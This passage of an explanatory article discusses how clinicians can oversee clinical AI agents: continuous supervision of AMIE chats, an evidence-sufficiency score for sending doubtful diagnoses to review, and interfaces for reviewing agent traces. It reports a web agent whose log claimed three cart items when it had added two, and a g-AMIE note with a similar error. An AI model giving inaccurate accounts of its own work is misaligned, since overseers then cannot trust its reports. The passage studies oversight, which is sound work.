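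A chat that the supervisor never stopped can still contain a mistake. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses omitted the final diagnosis in ten of the 98 cases. The supervisor was very unlikely to have known this during the chat, because the researchers established the final diagnosis from patients' records eight weeks after the appointment, in some cases with the help of later tests. A live supervisor can catch a dangerous remark or an obvious factual error, but cannot check a diagnosis against results that do not yet exist.

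The supervision took at least as much physician time as the chats. Brodeur and colleagues call it "resource intensive" but give no figure for the hours in their results. With invented figures of 25 minutes for a chat and ten for the set-up and the conversation afterwards, 100 patients would have needed about 58 hours, or 19 hours for each of the three remarks. Some of the supervision time went on helping patients with passwords, microphones and screen sharing. Older patients often took longer because they typed slowly or had long lists of medicines.

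Patients still had their appointment with their own clinician, so the study added physician time for each patient. In 44 surveys from clinicians who had been able to read AMIE's summary or transcript, 75% found it helpful for preparing. But in 16 further cases the clinician could not read it before the appointment, and some said it arrived outside their usual preparation time, so they had to go over the same patient more than once.

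Continuous supervision was a sensible precaution for a first test with real patients, but a clinic could not keep it up for everyone. Giving each supervisor several chats at once would be cheaper, but it would change the task. The Boston supervisors had nothing else to watch, and Parasuraman's flight simulations suggest that people miss far more when monitoring is one of several jobs. Vedadi and colleagues describe an intermediate arrangement at Alan, a French telehealth company, where a general practitioner has to rate each of the chatbot's replies within 15 minutes, which still involves a doctor in every conversation.

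### Sending the doubtful cases to a clinician

Reviewing only some consultations would save more time, if the clinic can tell which ones need review. AMIE's confidence would be a poor guide, because Brodeur and colleagues found that it rose during the conversation whether or not the diagnosis was right, and was not associated with accuracy.

*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes an evidence check for a clinical AI agent, a small language model that a hospital can run on its own computers so that patients' records stay on site. The agent collects the history, examination findings, laboratory results and scans, then submits a diagnosis. The system then hides the diagnosis and the reasoning, and has the same model assess whether the collected evidence is sufficient to support any diagnosis.

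The model chooses among five levels, from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient", which count as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The system does not simply take the model's top choice. It reads the probability that the model gives to each level, and corrects for any built-in preference by subtracting the average probabilities the model gives when the input contains no evidence. After rescaling, the score is the weighted average

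score = 0.25·p₂ + 0.5·p₃ + 0.75·p₄ + p₅

where p₂ to p₅ are the corrected probabilities of the second to fifth levels. If these are 5%, 10%, 25% and 60%, for example, the score is 0.85.

Hiding the reasoning matters because a plausible argument can make a wrong diagnosis look well supported. The physicians in the study by Yan and colleagues often preferred an AI system's reasoning even though its answer was wrong, and a model's own arguments may affect its judgment just as easily. The score also separates cases more finely than a direct question about confidence. When Qiu and colleagues asked the model how likely its diagnosis was to be right, it gave 1.0 or 0.95 in more than 60% of cases, so its answers could not be used to pick out the best half.

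They tested the method on 551 acute cases from a benchmark based on hospital records. The agent's diagnosis was wrong in 88 of them. When the system accepted the half with the highest scores and sent the other half, roughly 275 cases, to clinicians, 85 of the errors went to review and three were accepted. Accepting a random half would have left about 44 errors unreviewed. Selecting by the probability of the words in the diagnosis, a common alternative, left 28. Running each consultation five times and checking whether the answers agreed was as accurate as the new score, but needed five times the computing.

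The rule sent those 85 errors to clinicians, but clinicians would not necessarily catch them all. Suppose a reviewer notices 70% of the wrong diagnoses in front of her. She would catch about 62 of the 88 if she reviewed every case, and about 60 if she reviewed only the selected half, so halving her work would mean missing about two more errors. If the time saved let her read more carefully and notice 80%, she would catch 68, more than if she had reviewed everything. In either case, she would miss far more errors than the three that the rule let through.

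Nearly a third of the selected cases contain a wrong diagnosis, compared with 16% of all cases, so the clinician would correct a larger share of the cases she reviews. Reviewing the selected half would therefore take more than half the time needed to review every case.

The method worked better on some groups of cases than on others. Before using it, a hospital is supposed to test it on its own cases and let the agent decide alone only if at least 95% of the accepted diagnoses are right, after allowing for chance. If one run of each consultation does not meet that standard, the hospital tries five, and if those fail too, clinicians review everything. For 599 patients with acute abdominal pain, whose conditions are easy to confuse, a single run reached 96.67%, which was too close to 95% to rule out chance, so the researchers used five. On a benchmark that covers many specialties, the agent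 was right in 48% of cases, so clinicians reviewed them all. They also reviewed all cases for liver cancer patients whose records lacked scans.

So targeted review saves the most time where the agent is already good. It also cannot flag a case where the evidence looks complete but the agent misreads it, as may happen with an unusual form of a disease. A clinic would still need to audit a small random sample of the accepted cases to find such errors.

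### Clearer records of the agent's work

The other remedy is to make each review easier. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried this with an agent that does tasks on the web, such as ordering a pizza or comparing ticket prices. Their three studies, with 12 participants each, were not clinical, but the task was much like that of g-AMIE's reviewers. Participants had to judge an agent's result from a long record of its steps, known as a trace.

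With the original interface, participants found the trace wordy and repetitive, and missed small errors that changed the result. Ten of 12 attempts to calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the log listed three items as added to a shopping cart when the agent had added only two, and the participant believed the log. g-AMIE's note about the gallbladder contained the same kind of mistake. A reviewer can find such a mistake only by comparing the summary with what happened.

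The researchers then compared three ways to condense the trace: a flowchart of the process, a set of citations, and a list of the task's requirements. Participants found the most errors with the list of requirements and the fewest with the flowchart. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. The flowchart seems to have encouraged this reasoning, because it showed a sensible plan and hid the step that had gone wrong.

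The final interface set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with it. Their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers do not consider meaningful, and with 12 participants, the true effect could be a moderate improvement or a moderate decline. But when participants missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than with the old interface.

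If a hospital shortened g-AMIE's notes and replaced the long paragraphs with bullet points, its physicians would probably work faster and like the notes better, but neither would show that they were catching more mistakes. Listing g-AMIE's assumptions could be more useful if the list included what it had not asked. g-AMIE missed about a third of the examiners' warning signs, and a physician can easily overlook a question that appears in neither the transcript nor the note. If the screen showed that g-AMIE had not asked a patient with a headache about fever or a stiff neck, the physician could phone the patient before approving the message.
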